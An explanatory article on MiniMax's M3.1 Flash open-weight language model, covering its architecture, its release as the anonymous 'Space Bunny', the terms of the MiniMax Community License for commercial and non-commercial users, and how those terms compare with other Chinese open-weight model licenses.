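# MiniMax M3.1 Flash: License Terms and Deployment of the Open Weights

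## What MiniMax released in October 2026

MiniMax M3.1 Flash is a large language model from MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai that also makes models for video, speech and music. It takes in text, images and video and answers in text. MiniMax intends it mainly for programming and for agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out tasks over many steps. MiniMax began selling access to the model over the internet on October 19, 2026. On October 23 it published the model's weights, so that anyone could download and run the model.

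The model's predecessor, M3, launched on June 1, 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. The two models are the same size, although AI companies tend to use "Flash" for a smaller, cheaper model. MiniMax made M3.1 Flash cheaper to run by changing how the model stores its numbers and how it processes long inputs. A "Pro" version is to follow.

### Tokens, weights and experts

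A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. MiniMax charges $0.15 per million tokens sent to M3.1 Flash and $0.60 per million tokens the model generates. Its context, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is limited to 1 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words by the usual rule of thumb.

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets inside the model. They determine what it writes in response to an input. Running a trained model on new input is called inference, and it needs only the weights and suitable software. Anyone who has both can use the model without MiniMax's help, and MiniMax has no technical way to take back their copy of the weights.

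M3.1 Flash has about 428 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them, its active parameters, for any one token. It uses so few because it is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through every part of the network. A mixture of experts contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. M3 has 128 experts and activates 4 per token, according to the chip maker NVIDIA. M3.1 Flash is the same size as M3, so it probably keeps those counts. If it does, roughly 418 billion of its parameters belong to the experts, and each token uses one thirty-second of those, or about 13 billion. The other 10 billion or so are in parts of the model that every token passes through.

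So M3.1 Flash needs about as much calculation per token as a 23-billion-parameter model, but it needs more memory than such a model. The next token may go to different experts, and a machine that had to fetch them from disk each time would be very slow. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash*, a guide from a company that prepares compressed copies of models, therefore tells users to plan to hold all the weights in memory.

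Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a file to around a quarter of its size, but each number can then take only 16 values instead of 65,536, so every weight is rounded. The rounding can make the model's answers worse. Developers mainly limit the damage by letting small blocks of numbers share a scale factor, which spreads the few available values over the range each block needs, and by applying the rounding during training so that the model learns to work with it (quantization-aware training). MiniMax did both with M3.1 Flash, and most of the weights it published are in a 4-bit format. Outsiders can quantize the files further, as Unsloth has done, to fit the model onto smaller machines.

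### Downloading a model and buying access to one

A customer who buys access uses an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The customer's software sends text to MiniMax's servers, where the model runs and returns an answer, and MiniMax bills the customer for the tokens. The weights stay on those servers, and the customer needs no special hardware. The terms of service determine what the customer may do.

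Because the weights are open, users can download the files and run the model on machines they own or rent. Their prompts and answers can then stay on those machines, and MiniMax can't cut off their access by changing its prices or policies. Users need enough memory to run the model and must comply with the MiniMax Community License, which is free for non-commercial use and sets conditions on commercial use. Chinese news reports of October 23 call the release 开源, "open source", but "open weights" is the safer term because it means only that anyone can download the parameters, whatever the license then permits.

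Downloaders also need an inference framework, which is software that loads the weights onto the chips, converts requests into tokens, runs them through the model and shares the machine's time among many users. vLLM and SGLang are two common open-source frameworks. A model with an unusual design often needs new framework code to run at all, or to run fast. vLLM's developers had such code ready on the day the weights appeared ("day-0 support"), though in a special package. They warned that the code still had to pass review before it reached the project's regular nightly builds, which usually takes about a week (vLLM, 2026).

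Inference providers are a middle option between MiniMax's own API and self-hosting. They run a model on their own servers and sell access to it, often alongside dozens of other models. Their customers use an API, much as MiniMax's do. Because the provider runs the downloaded weights commercially, it needs suitable hardware and must meet the license's conditions for commercial use.

### From Space Bunny to the open weights

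People used an early form of the model for almost four weeks before they knew who had made it. According to *Space Bunny* (Blanco, 2026), a free model called Space Bunny appeared on September 23 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and on OpenCode, a coding tool. It had a context of 1 million tokens, and its maker was anonymous. Blanco explains that companies release models anonymously to see how people react before they attach their name.

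Outsiders soon had a good guess about who made Space Bunny. Each family of models splits text into tokens in its own way, so anyone can compare models by sending them the same passages. Two independent studies of this kind, cited by Blanco, placed Space Bunny in the MiniMax family. Another hint came on September 27, when MiniMax opened a model named M3.1-Flash-Preview in MiniMax Code, its own programming tool. The source for that date, DoNews' *MiniMax上线M3.1-Flash-Preview模型并推出限时福利* (2026), is a short notice written by a language model, so it is slightly less reliable than the others. On September 29, no company had yet claimed Space Bunny, and 爱范儿's *AI圈杀出新顶流，神秘太空兔能用涂鸦做网站* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, could not identify its maker. The report describes giving the model a rough pen sketch of a record seller's web page and getting a working site in under five minutes.

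In its October 19 launch post, MiniMax identified Space Bunny as "an early version" of M3.1 Flash and offered the finished model through its API, a subscription called M Plan, and MiniMax Code. People who tried the model in September therefore used a version that may differ from the one now available for download. In the post's only sentence about the weights, MiniMax promised to release them later but gave no date.

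The weights came four days after the launch on October 19. The earliest report with a clock time is *MiniMax M3.1 Flash开源* (每日经济新闻, 2026), which the Chinese business daily published at 09:03 Beijing time on Friday, October 23. *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线三天处理超100万亿Token，今日正式开源* (刘, 2026) followed seven minutes later and places the launch in the evening, so the gap was closer to three and a half days.

Tenstorrent, a North American chip company that also sells access to models on its own hardware, dates the release of the weights to October 22. Time zones can explain the difference, since 09:03 on October 23 in Beijing was 21:03 on October 22 in Toronto and 18:03 in California. *MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Now Live on Tenstorrent*, a reprint of Tenstorrent's statement on the industry news site Design & Reuse, is dated November 2 but keeps the original wording that MiniMax released the weights "today", so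 anyone who reads only the reprint will date the release ten days too late.

### What the download contains

The main part of the package is the checkpoint, the set of files that holds the weights. It is 250.1 gigabytes, according to vLLM, compared with 451.5 for the 8-bit version of M3. MiniMax published it on Hugging Face, an American model-sharing site, as MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. MiniMax also worked with ModelScope (魔搭), a similar Chinese site, on the release, according to 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026).

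TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026), citing the Hugging Face page, describes a model with about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, that accepts text, image and video inputs and has a context of up to 1 million tokens. Unsloth, whose engineers had the files before their public release, gives the same figures.

M3.1 Flash uses sparse attention, which limits how many earlier tokens the model reads in full when it writes a new one. A standard model compares each new token with every earlier token, so the work per token grows with the context. In M3.1 Flash, the context is divided into blocks of 128 tokens, and a small component called the indexer scores each block by how relevant it looks to the current token. The model then reads only the 16 best blocks in full, always including the most recent one, for a maximum of 2,048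 tokens however long the context is. The indexer still scans the whole context, but it reads far less data per token than full attention would. M3 already worked this way except in its first three attention layers, and 凤凰网科技 reports that MiniMax has now converted those too.

MiniMax also supplies a DSpark draft model for speculative decoding. A language model ordinarily writes one token per pass through its network. In speculative decoding, a much smaller draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, as Modular's *MiniMax M3* explains. Each accepted guess saves the large model a separate pass, so the time saved depends on how often the draft model guesses correctly. When the large model rejects a guess, it discards the guesses after it and continues from there. In vLLM's suggested settings, the draft model proposes seven tokens at a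 time on NVIDIA chips and three on AMD chips.

TechNode mentions guides for running the model with SGLang and vLLM, and support for several makes of chip through FlagOS, a software project of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. vLLM's own recipes split the model across four NVIDIA or four AMD data-center processors.

### Who produced the evidence

Much of the published information about M3.1 Flash comes from MiniMax. The company wrote the license and published the benchmark scores, including 73.7% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long programming tasks, and 61.7 on OSWorld V2, a test of operating a computer. The Chinese press reports of October 23 all draw on one company announcement, so they don't independently confirm the parameter counts or the number of tokens users processed in the first 72 hours.

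MiniMax named eight Chinese chip makers, along with NVIDIA and AMD, as launch-day partners. 刘 writes that MiniMax "will" work with such companies to get the model running on their chips, while 凤凰网科技 reports that it already runs on them. Both articles appeared on the same morning, and 刘's more cautious wording is the better guide to what had happened by then.

Engineers who work with the files can check more for themselves. vLLM and Unsloth could measure the checkpoint's size and look up its number formats, and anyone with enough disk space can do the same. Their figures for speed and for the quality of compressed copies need more caution, because they depend on settings the engineers chose and both groups want people to use their software. Claims from chip makers and inference providers are similarly mixed in reliability. In its statement, for example, Tenstorrent describes how it serves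 the model but repeats MiniMax's benchmark results.

SemiAnalysis has no model of its own to promote. The speed tests in its *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks* are the best available check on vendors' numbers because they come from public runs that others can reproduce. However, Tenstorrent tunes its systems on the same recorded coding sessions that SemiAnalysis uses in its AgentX test, and vLLM presents its own results on AgentX, so a good score there may not carry over to other kinds of work.

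Outside MiniMax, the main records of the model's use come from the platforms that carry it. EconoTimes' *MiniMax Releases M3.1 Flash After Space Bunny Leads OpenCode Usage* (2026), for example, relies on OpenCode's daily counts. Such counts cover only the platform's own traffic. Nobody has a comparable count for private copies, because a downloaded model can run without sending usage data to anyone.

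## What the license allows, requires and forbids

M3.1 Flash comes under the MiniMax Community License. Anyone may use, modify and share the weights free of charge for non-commercial purposes. Commercial users must credit the model publicly and send MiniMax one email, or get MiniMax's written permission first if the products involved bring in more than $20 million a year. Nobody may use the model for military purposes.

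Those terms come from the license that MiniMax published with M3, the closest full text to the M3.1 Flash license. The two licenses share a name. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash-GGUF*, a page with quantized copies of the new model, has the tag "minimax-community", which MiniMax also uses for M3. MiniMax has therefore probably changed little beyond the model's name. But all license wording quoted below is from the M3 text, so anyone with money at stake should check it against the license file in the M3.1 Flash download.

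### The free grant

MiniMax based its license on the MIT License, a common open-source license that lets people do almost anything with a program as long as they keep its copyright notice. MiniMax's version grants the rights to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute and sublicense, but only for "non-commercial purposes". It replaces the MIT License's right to sell copies with a right to "provide" them.

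The grant applies to "this software and associated documentation files", a phrase from the MIT License much older than downloadable language models. The phrase doesn't mention weights, but a later clause covers fine-tuning, so MiniMax plainly meant to include the weights.

The first condition is that every copy, or substantial portion of one, must include MiniMax's copyright notice and the permission notice. People who pass on the weights should therefore leave the license file in the folder. Someone who runs the model at home and shares nothing doesn't need to do anything to meet this condition.

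No sentence in the license grants commercial rights outright. The opening grant is for non-commercial purposes, and the second condition lists what commercial users must do. For smaller businesses, permission is implied by the words "you only need to send a one-time notice". The sensible reading is that a business that meets the conditions has permission, because the second condition would otherwise have no purpose. A hostile reader could still argue that the license never granted it.

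### What counts as Commercial Use

Commercial Use is use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The license gives three examples:

- offering third parties, for a fee, products or services that use, incorporate or rely on the model
- using an API for the model commercially, including to support commercial products or operations
- deploying or providing a modified version, such as a fine-tuned one, for a commercial purpose

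Whether a use is commercial depends on its purpose, not on who the user is. A charity that sells access to the model is a commercial user, while a bank employee who tries the model at home on a weekend is not.

It is hard to say whether writing commercial software with the model counts as commercial use. A developer might run M3.1 Flash on a workstation and have it write code for an app that the developer sells. The finished app doesn't contain the model or need it to run, so one can argue that the app doesn't "rely on" it and that the license is aimed at companies that offer the model to customers. But the developer is using the model to make money, which is commercial advantage in the ordinary sense.

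The wording favors the broader interpretation. The examples come after the phrase "without limitation", so a use can be commercial without resembling any of them. The API example may also apply to local use, because coding tools usually reach a local model through the inference framework's API, even when everything runs on one machine. A developer who uses that API to build a product for sale is arguably using it to support a commercial product.

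Users noticed the problem soon after M3 came out. In a discussion on MiniMax's Hugging Face page for M3, most commenters thanked the company for improving its license, but one objected that the definition and the examples conflict. The commenter wrote that, on a strict reading, almost everything would need permission and the public credit, while many people believed that the conditions applied only to service providers. The commenter asked which was right, but MiniMax had not answered in the thread by June 2026.

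MiniMax's earlier statements favor a lenient view. The license for M2.7, an older model, defined Commercial Use the same way but required written authorization for all of it. In an argument on MiniMax's page for that model, Ryan Lee, who speaks for the company to developers, wrote that personal use was completely free and that enterprise use was "not necessarily paid". Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, also reports that Lee said people could use M2.7 for coding on their own machines at no charge. According to *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026), an entry in ScanCode LicenseDB's public catalogue of software licenses, one version of the M2.7 license expressly made personal self-hosted coding and some academic use free.

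The M3 license has no such clause. MiniMax may have dropped it because most commercial users now only have to send an email and display a credit, so an exemption matters less. But a lawyer could argue that MiniMax knew how to exempt self-hosted coding and chose not to do it again. Lee's assurances about M2.7 don't settle this. As one developer complained in the same thread, a company should put its promises in the license, not leave them to an employee who may lack the authority to interpret it.

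Some developers in the M2.7 thread went too far in arguing that Linux would contain illegal code if a volunteer used the model to fix a bug in it and companies then ran it on their servers. Whether a use is commercial depends on what the person using the model primarily intends, and a volunteer fixing a graphics driver doesn't intend commercial advantage. The license also has no clause about the model's output, so it is hard to see how it could bind people who only receive the code. The worry is more reasonable when a paid developer uses the model to write the same patch at work.

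### The credit, the email and the authorization

Commercial users must "prominently display" a credit, which for M3 is "Built with MiniMax M3". If the new model follows the same pattern, its credit would be "Built with MiniMax M3.1-Flash". The credit can appear in any one of these places: a related website, a user interface, a blog post, an about page or the product's documentation. A line deep in a technical manual might not count as prominent, however. The requirement applies regardless of revenue, so a company that obtains written authorization must still display the credit unless MiniMax waives it.

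A business below the $20 million threshold must also send MiniMax a one-time email. The license specifies the subject line but not the content, and it sets no deadline. The business doesn't need to wait for an answer, and MiniMax charges no fee for the notice.

A business above the threshold needs "separate, prior written authorization". The license sets no price, approval criteria or deadline for a reply, so MiniMax has full discretion to refuse, charge money or attach further conditions. The license also doesn't define how to count a year's revenue. A fast-growing company could pass $20 million over the last twelve months without having reached it in any calendar year, and the license has no rule on whether such a company must stop using the model while it waits for MiniMax's decision.

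### Warranty, prohibited uses and territory

MiniMax provides the model "as is" and accepts no liability for damage. This language comes almost unchanged from the MIT License. If the model writes code with a security hole, the user bears the loss. MiniMax also disclaims any warranty of "noninfringement", so it doesn't promise that the model is free of other people's intellectual property. A business that wants protection against copyright claims would have to negotiate it separately with MiniMax or with a company that hosts the model.

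An appendix lists five prohibited uses, and these apply to everyone, including hobbyists:

- generating or spreading content that applicable law prohibits
- assisting or supporting any military purpose
- exploiting or harming minors
- generating or spreading false information with intent to cause harm
- promoting discrimination or hate speech on the basis of race, religion, disability, sex and similar characteristics

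The military ban is the broadest of these. Users may not "assist with, engage in or otherwise support any military purpose", and the license has no exception for defensive work, medicine or research. It also doesn't distinguish between countries, so on its face it applies to China's armed forces as much as to any other. A weapons designer clearly may not use the model. But the license doesn't define "military purpose", so it is less clear whether a company that sells accounting software to an army may use the model to write that software. Accounting isn't a military purpose in itself, but the software would support an organization that has one.

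Users also agree not to "allow others to use" the model in these ways, which matters to anyone who offers it to the public. A hosting company can hardly check every request, but it would be wise to include the same prohibitions in its own terms and act when it learns of a violation.

The M3 license grants the same rights everywhere, including in the European Union and the United States, and NVIDIA (2026) lists the deployment geography of its own M3 copy as global. Local law still applies, and the ban on illegal content doesn't specify whose law is "applicable". The license also has no clause on governing law or courts, so in a dispute, MiniMax and a German company, for example, might first have to argue about where to hold the case and which country's law to use.

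### Six cases

The table shows the most likely result for six kinds of user under the M3 wording. All six must also avoid the listed prohibited uses.

| User | Commercial Use? | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| University lab doing ordinary research | Probably not | Keep the notices on any copies it shares |
| Startup earning $1 million from a product built on the model | Yes | Display the credit and send the email |
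| Company earning $150 million, of which $1 million comes from a product built on the model | Yes | Display the credit and send the email |
| Large firm using the model only as an internal coding assistant | Probably | Unclear; anything from nothing to obtaining authorization |
| Inference provider | Yes | Display the credit; send the email or obtain authorization, depending on revenue |
| Publisher of a fine-tuned or quantized copy | Depends on the purpose | Keep the notices; meet the commercial conditions if they apply |

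The M3 license doesn't mention universities, so a university lab relies on the general definition. Research for publication isn't primarily for commercial advantage, even if the university charges tuition or someone later turns the results into a product. A project that a company funds to improve its own product probably counts as commercial. A lab funded by a defense ministry has a separate problem, because the military ban covers non-commercial work too.

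**The startup** sells a product that uses the model, but its revenue is far below the threshold, so it owes MiniMax no money. If its revenue doubles every year from $1 million, it passes $20 million in the fifth year. It should ask for authorization well before then, because the license requires "prior" permission and MiniMax has no duty to answer quickly.

Whether **the company earning $150 million** needs written permission depends on whose revenue counts. The M3 license requires authorization "if such products and services generate more than 20 million US dollars", and "such" refers to the products or services for which the company uses the model. This company's product generates $1 million, so an email is enough. SemiAnalysis summarizes the rule as a threshold of $20 million in annual revenue, without mentioning products and services, so a reader would naturally apply it to the whole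 company and conclude that the company needs written permission. But the license text is binding, and it doesn't require written permission in this case.

The company's position is weaker if the model is a feature of a larger product. Suppose the company adds an M3.1 Flash assistant to accounting software that earns $60 million a year. The clause refers to the product's revenue, with no deduction for parts unrelated to the model, so the whole $60 million probably counts. If the company sold the assistant as a separate add-on earning $1 million a year, it could argue that only the add-on's revenue counts. Revenue from several products is probably combined, because the clause refers to "products and services" in the plural. Two products earning $12 million each would then put a company over the threshold, though neither would alone.

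**The internal coding assistant.** It is unclear which conditions apply when a large firm gives its programmers M3.1 Flash. The firm wants them to work faster, which is a commercial advantage, and the API example expressly includes support for commercial "operations", so this is probably Commercial Use. However, the duties to display a credit and contact MiniMax apply when a business uses the model "for your products or services". If the programmers work on software that the firm sells, the firm is arguably using the model for all of those products, and their combined revenue could be in the billions. It would then need authorization. The firm could reply that the assistant is an internal tool that generates no revenue, so an email is enough, or that the conditions don't apply to it at all.

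That last argument is risky for the firm. If its use is commercial but isn't for a product or service, the use falls outside both the conditions for commercial users and the grant for non-commercial ones, so a strict reader could conclude that the firm has no permission at all. MiniMax is unlikely to have intended this, and courts in many countries tend to interpret unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them, which would help the firm. Still, a large company has more to lose from a dispute than from asking, so the practical step is to get MiniMax's answer in writing before rolling out the assistant.

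**The inference provider.** A company that sells access to the model is a commercial user under both the first and the second example, but it is unclear how much of its revenue counts toward the $20 million threshold. If the "service" is its M3.1 Flash endpoint, few providers will reach the threshold soon. At MiniMax's own prices, $20 million buys about 33 trillion generated tokens or about 133 trillion input tokens. Cached input, which is text the server has already processed in an earlier request, costs a tenth as much as other input, so it would take ten times as many tokens. If the "service" is the provider's whole platform, including dozens of other models, a large provider is over the threshold from the first day. Counting only the endpoint's revenue is the more natural interpretation when customers choose and pay for each model separately, but a provider that charges a flat subscription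 for all its models would find this harder to argue.

MiniMax also had providers in mind when it tightened its commercial terms for M2.7. In a statement that a developer quotes in the M2.7 thread, Lee complained that some hosted copies were noticeably worse than the original, for example because the host had quantized them too aggressively, and that users then blamed MiniMax. The M3 license doesn't do much about this. It has no quality standard, so a provider below the threshold can serve a poor copy and must still put MiniMax's name on it. Above the threshold, MiniMax can make quality a condition of its authorization. Several developers suggested that MiniMax should instead control its trademark and let only providers that meet a standard use the name, which would address the problem more directly.

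It is also unclear whether the license imposes duties on a provider's customers. The definition of Commercial Use includes the commercial use of APIs, which suggests that a business may have duties even if it never downloads the weights. But the license grants rights to people who obtain a copy of the software, and a customer who only sends requests to a server does not obtain one. One commenter in the M2.7 thread thought the provider's own deal with the model's maker would cover customers. As an example, the commenter said that the coding tool Cursor, which used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model through the provider Fireworks AI, had to follow Fireworks' terms and not Moonshot's. The commenter stated that this was not legal advice. A customer can reduce the risk by asking whether its provider has authorization and whether that authorization extends to customers.

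The license grants the rights to modify and distribute M3.1 Flash, so a hobbyist can fine-tune it, or quantize it for smaller machines, and post the result for free. The hobbyist must include MiniMax's notices but doesn't have to release training data or mark what has changed.

When a company gives away modified copies, it is harder to classify the release as commercial or non-commercial, because companies often do this to attract customers. The third example of Commercial Use covers providing a modified version "for any commercial purpose", and publicity for a paid product could be such a purpose. NVIDIA was cautious with its quantized copy of M3. It kept the MiniMax Community License, displayed "Built with MiniMax M3" and described the copy as ready for non-commercial use. A business that downloads such a copy must still meet MiniMax's conditions for its own use.

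Some copies carry a license label that may be wrong. FlagOS, the chip-compatibility project, published a version of M3 for chips from the Chinese company Hygon under the Apache License 2.0, which allows commercial use without a revenue threshold or an email to the maker. A publisher normally can't grant more rights than it has, and MiniMax allows sublicensing only under its own conditions. FlagOS works with MiniMax and may have a separate agreement, but without evidence of one, a business shouldn't rely on the Apache label to avoid MiniMax's terms.

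### Whether the model is open source

The MiniMax Community License doesn't meet the Open Source Definition, the usual standard for the term "open source". The Open Source Initiative, a US nonprofit, maintains the definition's ten criteria.

The clearest conflict is with the sixth criterion, under which a license may not restrict anyone from using a program in a particular field. Business is one of the definition's own examples. AI Productivity's *MiniMax M2.7 Has Downloadable Weights But Bans Commercial Use*, a short news item about the older model, makes the same point. The M3 terms are milder, but they still restrict business use above $20 million and ban military use for everyone. MiniMax would have to remove both restrictions to meet this criterion.

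The written authorization causes a second conflict, this time with the seventh criterion, which requires that everyone who receives a program get the same rights without agreeing to an additional license. A company above the threshold needs such an agreement. The first criterion, which protects the right to sell software as part of a larger collection, is also a problem because MiniMax removed the word "sell" from the grant and attached conditions to commercial distribution.

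The "Built with" credit doesn't necessarily prevent the license from qualifying as open source. The Open Source Initiative has approved at least one license, the Common Public Attribution License, that requires a visible credit in a program's interface. The MiniMax license also meets several of the ten criteria. For example, it lets people modify the model and share the result, and it doesn't tie them to particular hardware or software.

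These criteria were written for programs, but the Open Source Initiative's 2024 standard for AI systems, the Open Source AI Definition, is no easier to meet. It requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and it asks developers to release the training code and detailed information about the training data along with the weights. TechNode mentions neither the code nor the data information in its account of the M3.1 Flash release. Even if MiniMax published both, the model would not meet the definition, because the license would still restrict its use.

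MiniMax nevertheless calls M3 "open-source" on its English page for that model. Its English launch post for M3.1 Flash does not use the term or mention a license. *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 开源模型权重，总参数 428B* (杨, 2026) reports that MiniMax announced in China that it was open-sourcing the model's weights, and 刘 uses nearly the same phrase. Both articles correctly identify the weights as what MiniMax released, but neither mentions the conditions on using them.

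Developers had already objected to this kind of language. In *"Open source" my ass*, a post on the M2.7 page, a user argued that a model isn't open source if people need a company's written permission to use it commercially, and called it "source available with a leash". In the other M2.7 thread, Lee conceded that MiniMax's original description of that license as a "modified MIT license" was a poor choice of framing. The company changed the description but continued to call its models open source.

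The difference between this license and a true open-source one is modest for a hobbyist or a small startup, but it can matter a great deal for a larger company, because many companies let their programmers use software under the MIT or Apache licenses without asking a lawyer. Companies shouldn't treat M3.1 Flash the same way, since one that assumes its license is "open source" could miss both the email it must send MiniMax and the permission it may need. ScanCode LicenseDB, whose categories help companies sort the licenses in their software, lists the older M2.7 license under "Non-Commercial".

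## How the terms compare with other open-weight licenses

MiniMax's terms for M3.1 Flash are looser than its spring 2026 terms for M2.7 but much stricter than its 2025 terms for M1. Among its Chinese rivals, DeepSeek and Zhipu place almost no requirements on ordinary businesses. Moonshot AI is stricter than MiniMax with companies that host its models and more lenient with companies that build products with them. These comparisons again rely on the M3 license text.

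### From M1 to M2.5

MiniMax has changed its license often. MiniMax-Text-01, an early language model, had a custom license, while M1 had the permissive Apache License 2.0, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. M2 was first labeled "mit" on its Hugging Face page, but MiniMax later changed the label to "modified-mit" in an edit titled *Update LICENSE*.

MiniMax (2026) wrote a custom license for M2.5, released on February 13, 2026. It grants free rights worldwide and doesn't distinguish between commercial and non-commercial use, so a company with billions in revenue could build on M2.5 without contacting MiniMax. People who pass the model on must include the license, mark the files they changed and keep a one-line notice.

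In other respects the M2.5 license is stricter than the M3 license. It has nine prohibited uses instead of five, and one of them is to "disparage" any individual or entity, which, read literally, prohibits using the model to write a harsh restaurant review. Users must cover MiniMax's losses if a third party makes a claim over their use of the model. A user who sues MiniMax claiming that the model infringes their intellectual property loses the license. MiniMax can also terminate the license after any breach, and the user must then delete the model. Disputes go to arbitration in Singapore under Singapore law. MiniMax left all of this out of the much shorter M3 license.

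### The M2.7 dispute

With M2.7, MiniMax kept the free grant for non-commercial use but required prior written authorization for all commercial use. The requirement had no revenue threshold, so it applied to individual developers as well as large companies.

MiniMax made the change very late. In the license discussion on MiniMax's page for M2.7, a developer linked to a version of the license from six hours before the public release and called it much more reasonable. Another user identified the file as LICENSE-MODEL and noted that MiniMax had never put it into effect. M2.5's license has the same file name, so MiniMax may have planned to release M2.7 on similar terms. In *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a poster complained that the model had a proper license until moments before its release and called it "wildly dishonest"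 to describe the result as open source.

Many of the objections concerned differences between MiniMax's statements and the license. MiniMax's Ryan Lee told the M2.7 thread that personal use came with "no strings attached". A commenter replied, correctly, that the bans on five uses applied to everyone, but was wrong to add that personal users had to display MiniMax's branding. The license required the "Built with" credit only for commercial use. The commenter's point about companies was better. Lee had invited them to ask for an exception, but the license still barred them from using the model for anything until MiniMax replied.

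The uncertainty also put off people with little money at stake. One user, in a group that ran models on graphics cards with 200 to 400 gigabytes of memory, liked MiniMax's models because few others were as good at that size. But the user considered switching because it was unclear whether projects that might eventually make even a little money were allowed.

Lee justified the ban mainly by the damage that poor hosted copies did to MiniMax's reputation. Lee complained of hosts that quantized the model too aggressively, formatted requests with the wrong template, or silently served a different model. Good hosts were hard to distinguish from the rest. This is a real problem, but the ban was too broad. It gave MiniMax a veto over every host, and it also applied to companies that ran the model only for their own staff, where a poor copy could not affect outsiders' opinion of MiniMax.

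Lee said that people inside MiniMax disagreed about whether to release the weights, and that this license was the best Lee could get. Lee warned that if developers responded only with anger, the colleagues who had opposed the release would use the thread as evidence. Some developers accepted this and thanked Lee for the effort. One critic answered that MiniMax should first agree internally on how it wanted to make money and then hire a lawyer who knew open-source licenses.

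MiniMax did make a concession on self-hosted coding. After Lee said that this use was free, the company added a fifth clause to the license, according to BestHub, a site for developers. That clause is probably the exemption in ScanCode LicenseDB's copy of the license.

The critic who recommended a lawyer had also proposed a compromise: a standard open-source license for most people, and a separate commercial license for production use above some size, such as 50 employees or a million tokens per hour. MiniMax's M3 license, released in June, is similar in that smaller businesses have light duties and only larger ones have to negotiate. There is no evidence that MiniMax got the idea from this thread, but in the mostly grateful discussion on its M3 page, users believed the company had listened, and one credited Lee with working through the problem with the company's lawyers.

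NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026), which documents a trial version of M3 on NVIDIA's servers, still gives the license as "Non-Commercial MiniMax License", which is close to the title of M2.7's license. A small business that relied on that label would reject M3, which it could use after sending one email.

### MiniMax's video, image and music models

MiniMax restricts some of its media models by territory. The August 2026 license for H3, a video model, excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. People there can use H3 through MiniMax's API but need a separate license to run the weights.

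MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!*, a discussion on the model's page, gives two reasons for the limits. The company is in a copyright lawsuit with major Hollywood studios over AI-generated video in the United States, and the rules for such video are still changing in the other three territories. MiniMax can filter requests on its own servers, but it can't control what people do with a downloaded copy. It describes the limits as temporary.

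MiniMax says it will license applicants from these territories after reviewing their plans and confirming they have safeguards. But when a user in the discussion asked about timing and requirements, Lee replied that applicants would get access automatically. Atlas Cloud (2026), which sells access to models, therefore considers the form effectively self-serve. If so, MiniMax gets a record of who agreed to its conditions but doesn't check whether they can meet them. The form also required a company name, and a hobbyist who asked what to enter got no answer in the thread.

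Legal risk also differs between the two ways of using H3. According to Atlas Cloud, people who run the weights must indemnify MiniMax, meaning that they pay if someone sues the company over what they did. Under its API terms, however, MiniMax will defend customers against patent and copyright claims if five conditions are met.

H3-Image, an image model that MiniMax released on November 10, has the same four exclusions, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026). MiniMax was therefore still using territorial limits 18 days after it released the M3.1 Flash weights. Such limits would make less sense for M3.1 Flash, which accepts images and video but produces only text. MiniMax says that text and code models face simpler regulation than video models.

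Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) lists a revenue threshold but no territorial exclusion for Music 3, a music model. Comfy, the only official reseller of MiniMax's commercial licenses for media models, says commercial use of Music 3 is free for companies with less than $20 million in aggregate yearly revenue. Companies above that need MiniMax's written authorization or a license through Comfy. M3 has the same $20 million threshold but applies it to revenue from products built on the model, so a company that earns $150 million in total and $1 million from such a product is over the threshold for Music 3 and under it for M3.

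Comfy also explains that the mention of Apache 2.0 in Music 3's license file refers only to Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that MiniMax fine-tuned to make Music 3. Some users had made the common mistake of concluding that they could use Music 3 itself under Apache 2.0.

### Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The *Kimi K3 License* (2026) starts from the MIT License, keeps the right to sell copies and explicitly names the weights. Its main condition applies to "Model as a Service", which means giving others access to the model, for example through an API, with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. A company in this business needs a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

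Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, used similar wording for GLM-5.3 in August, with a threshold of $10 billion, 500 times as high as MiniMax's. A hosting company above that threshold must pass a security review whose scope and method Zhipu decides. Brand and Lambert (2026) quote the clause in full in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT License, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze. The news site Forkast reports that DeepSeek used the MIT License for V4-Flash.

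| Model | Commercial use | Threshold | Credit | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3.1 Flash (M3 wording) | Allowed after one email; needs authorization above the threshold | $20 million a year from products or services that use the model | "Built with MiniMax" plus the model's name, for all commercial users | No exclusions |
| Kimi K3 | Allowed; hosting companies above the threshold need an agreement | $20 million in 12 months, counting all revenue of the company and its affiliates | "Kimi K3", only for products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | No exclusions |
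| GLM-5.3 | Allowed; hosting companies above the threshold must pass a security review | $10 billion in 12 months, counted the same way | Only the license notice | No exclusions |
| GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4-Flash | Allowed | None | Only the license notice | No exclusions |

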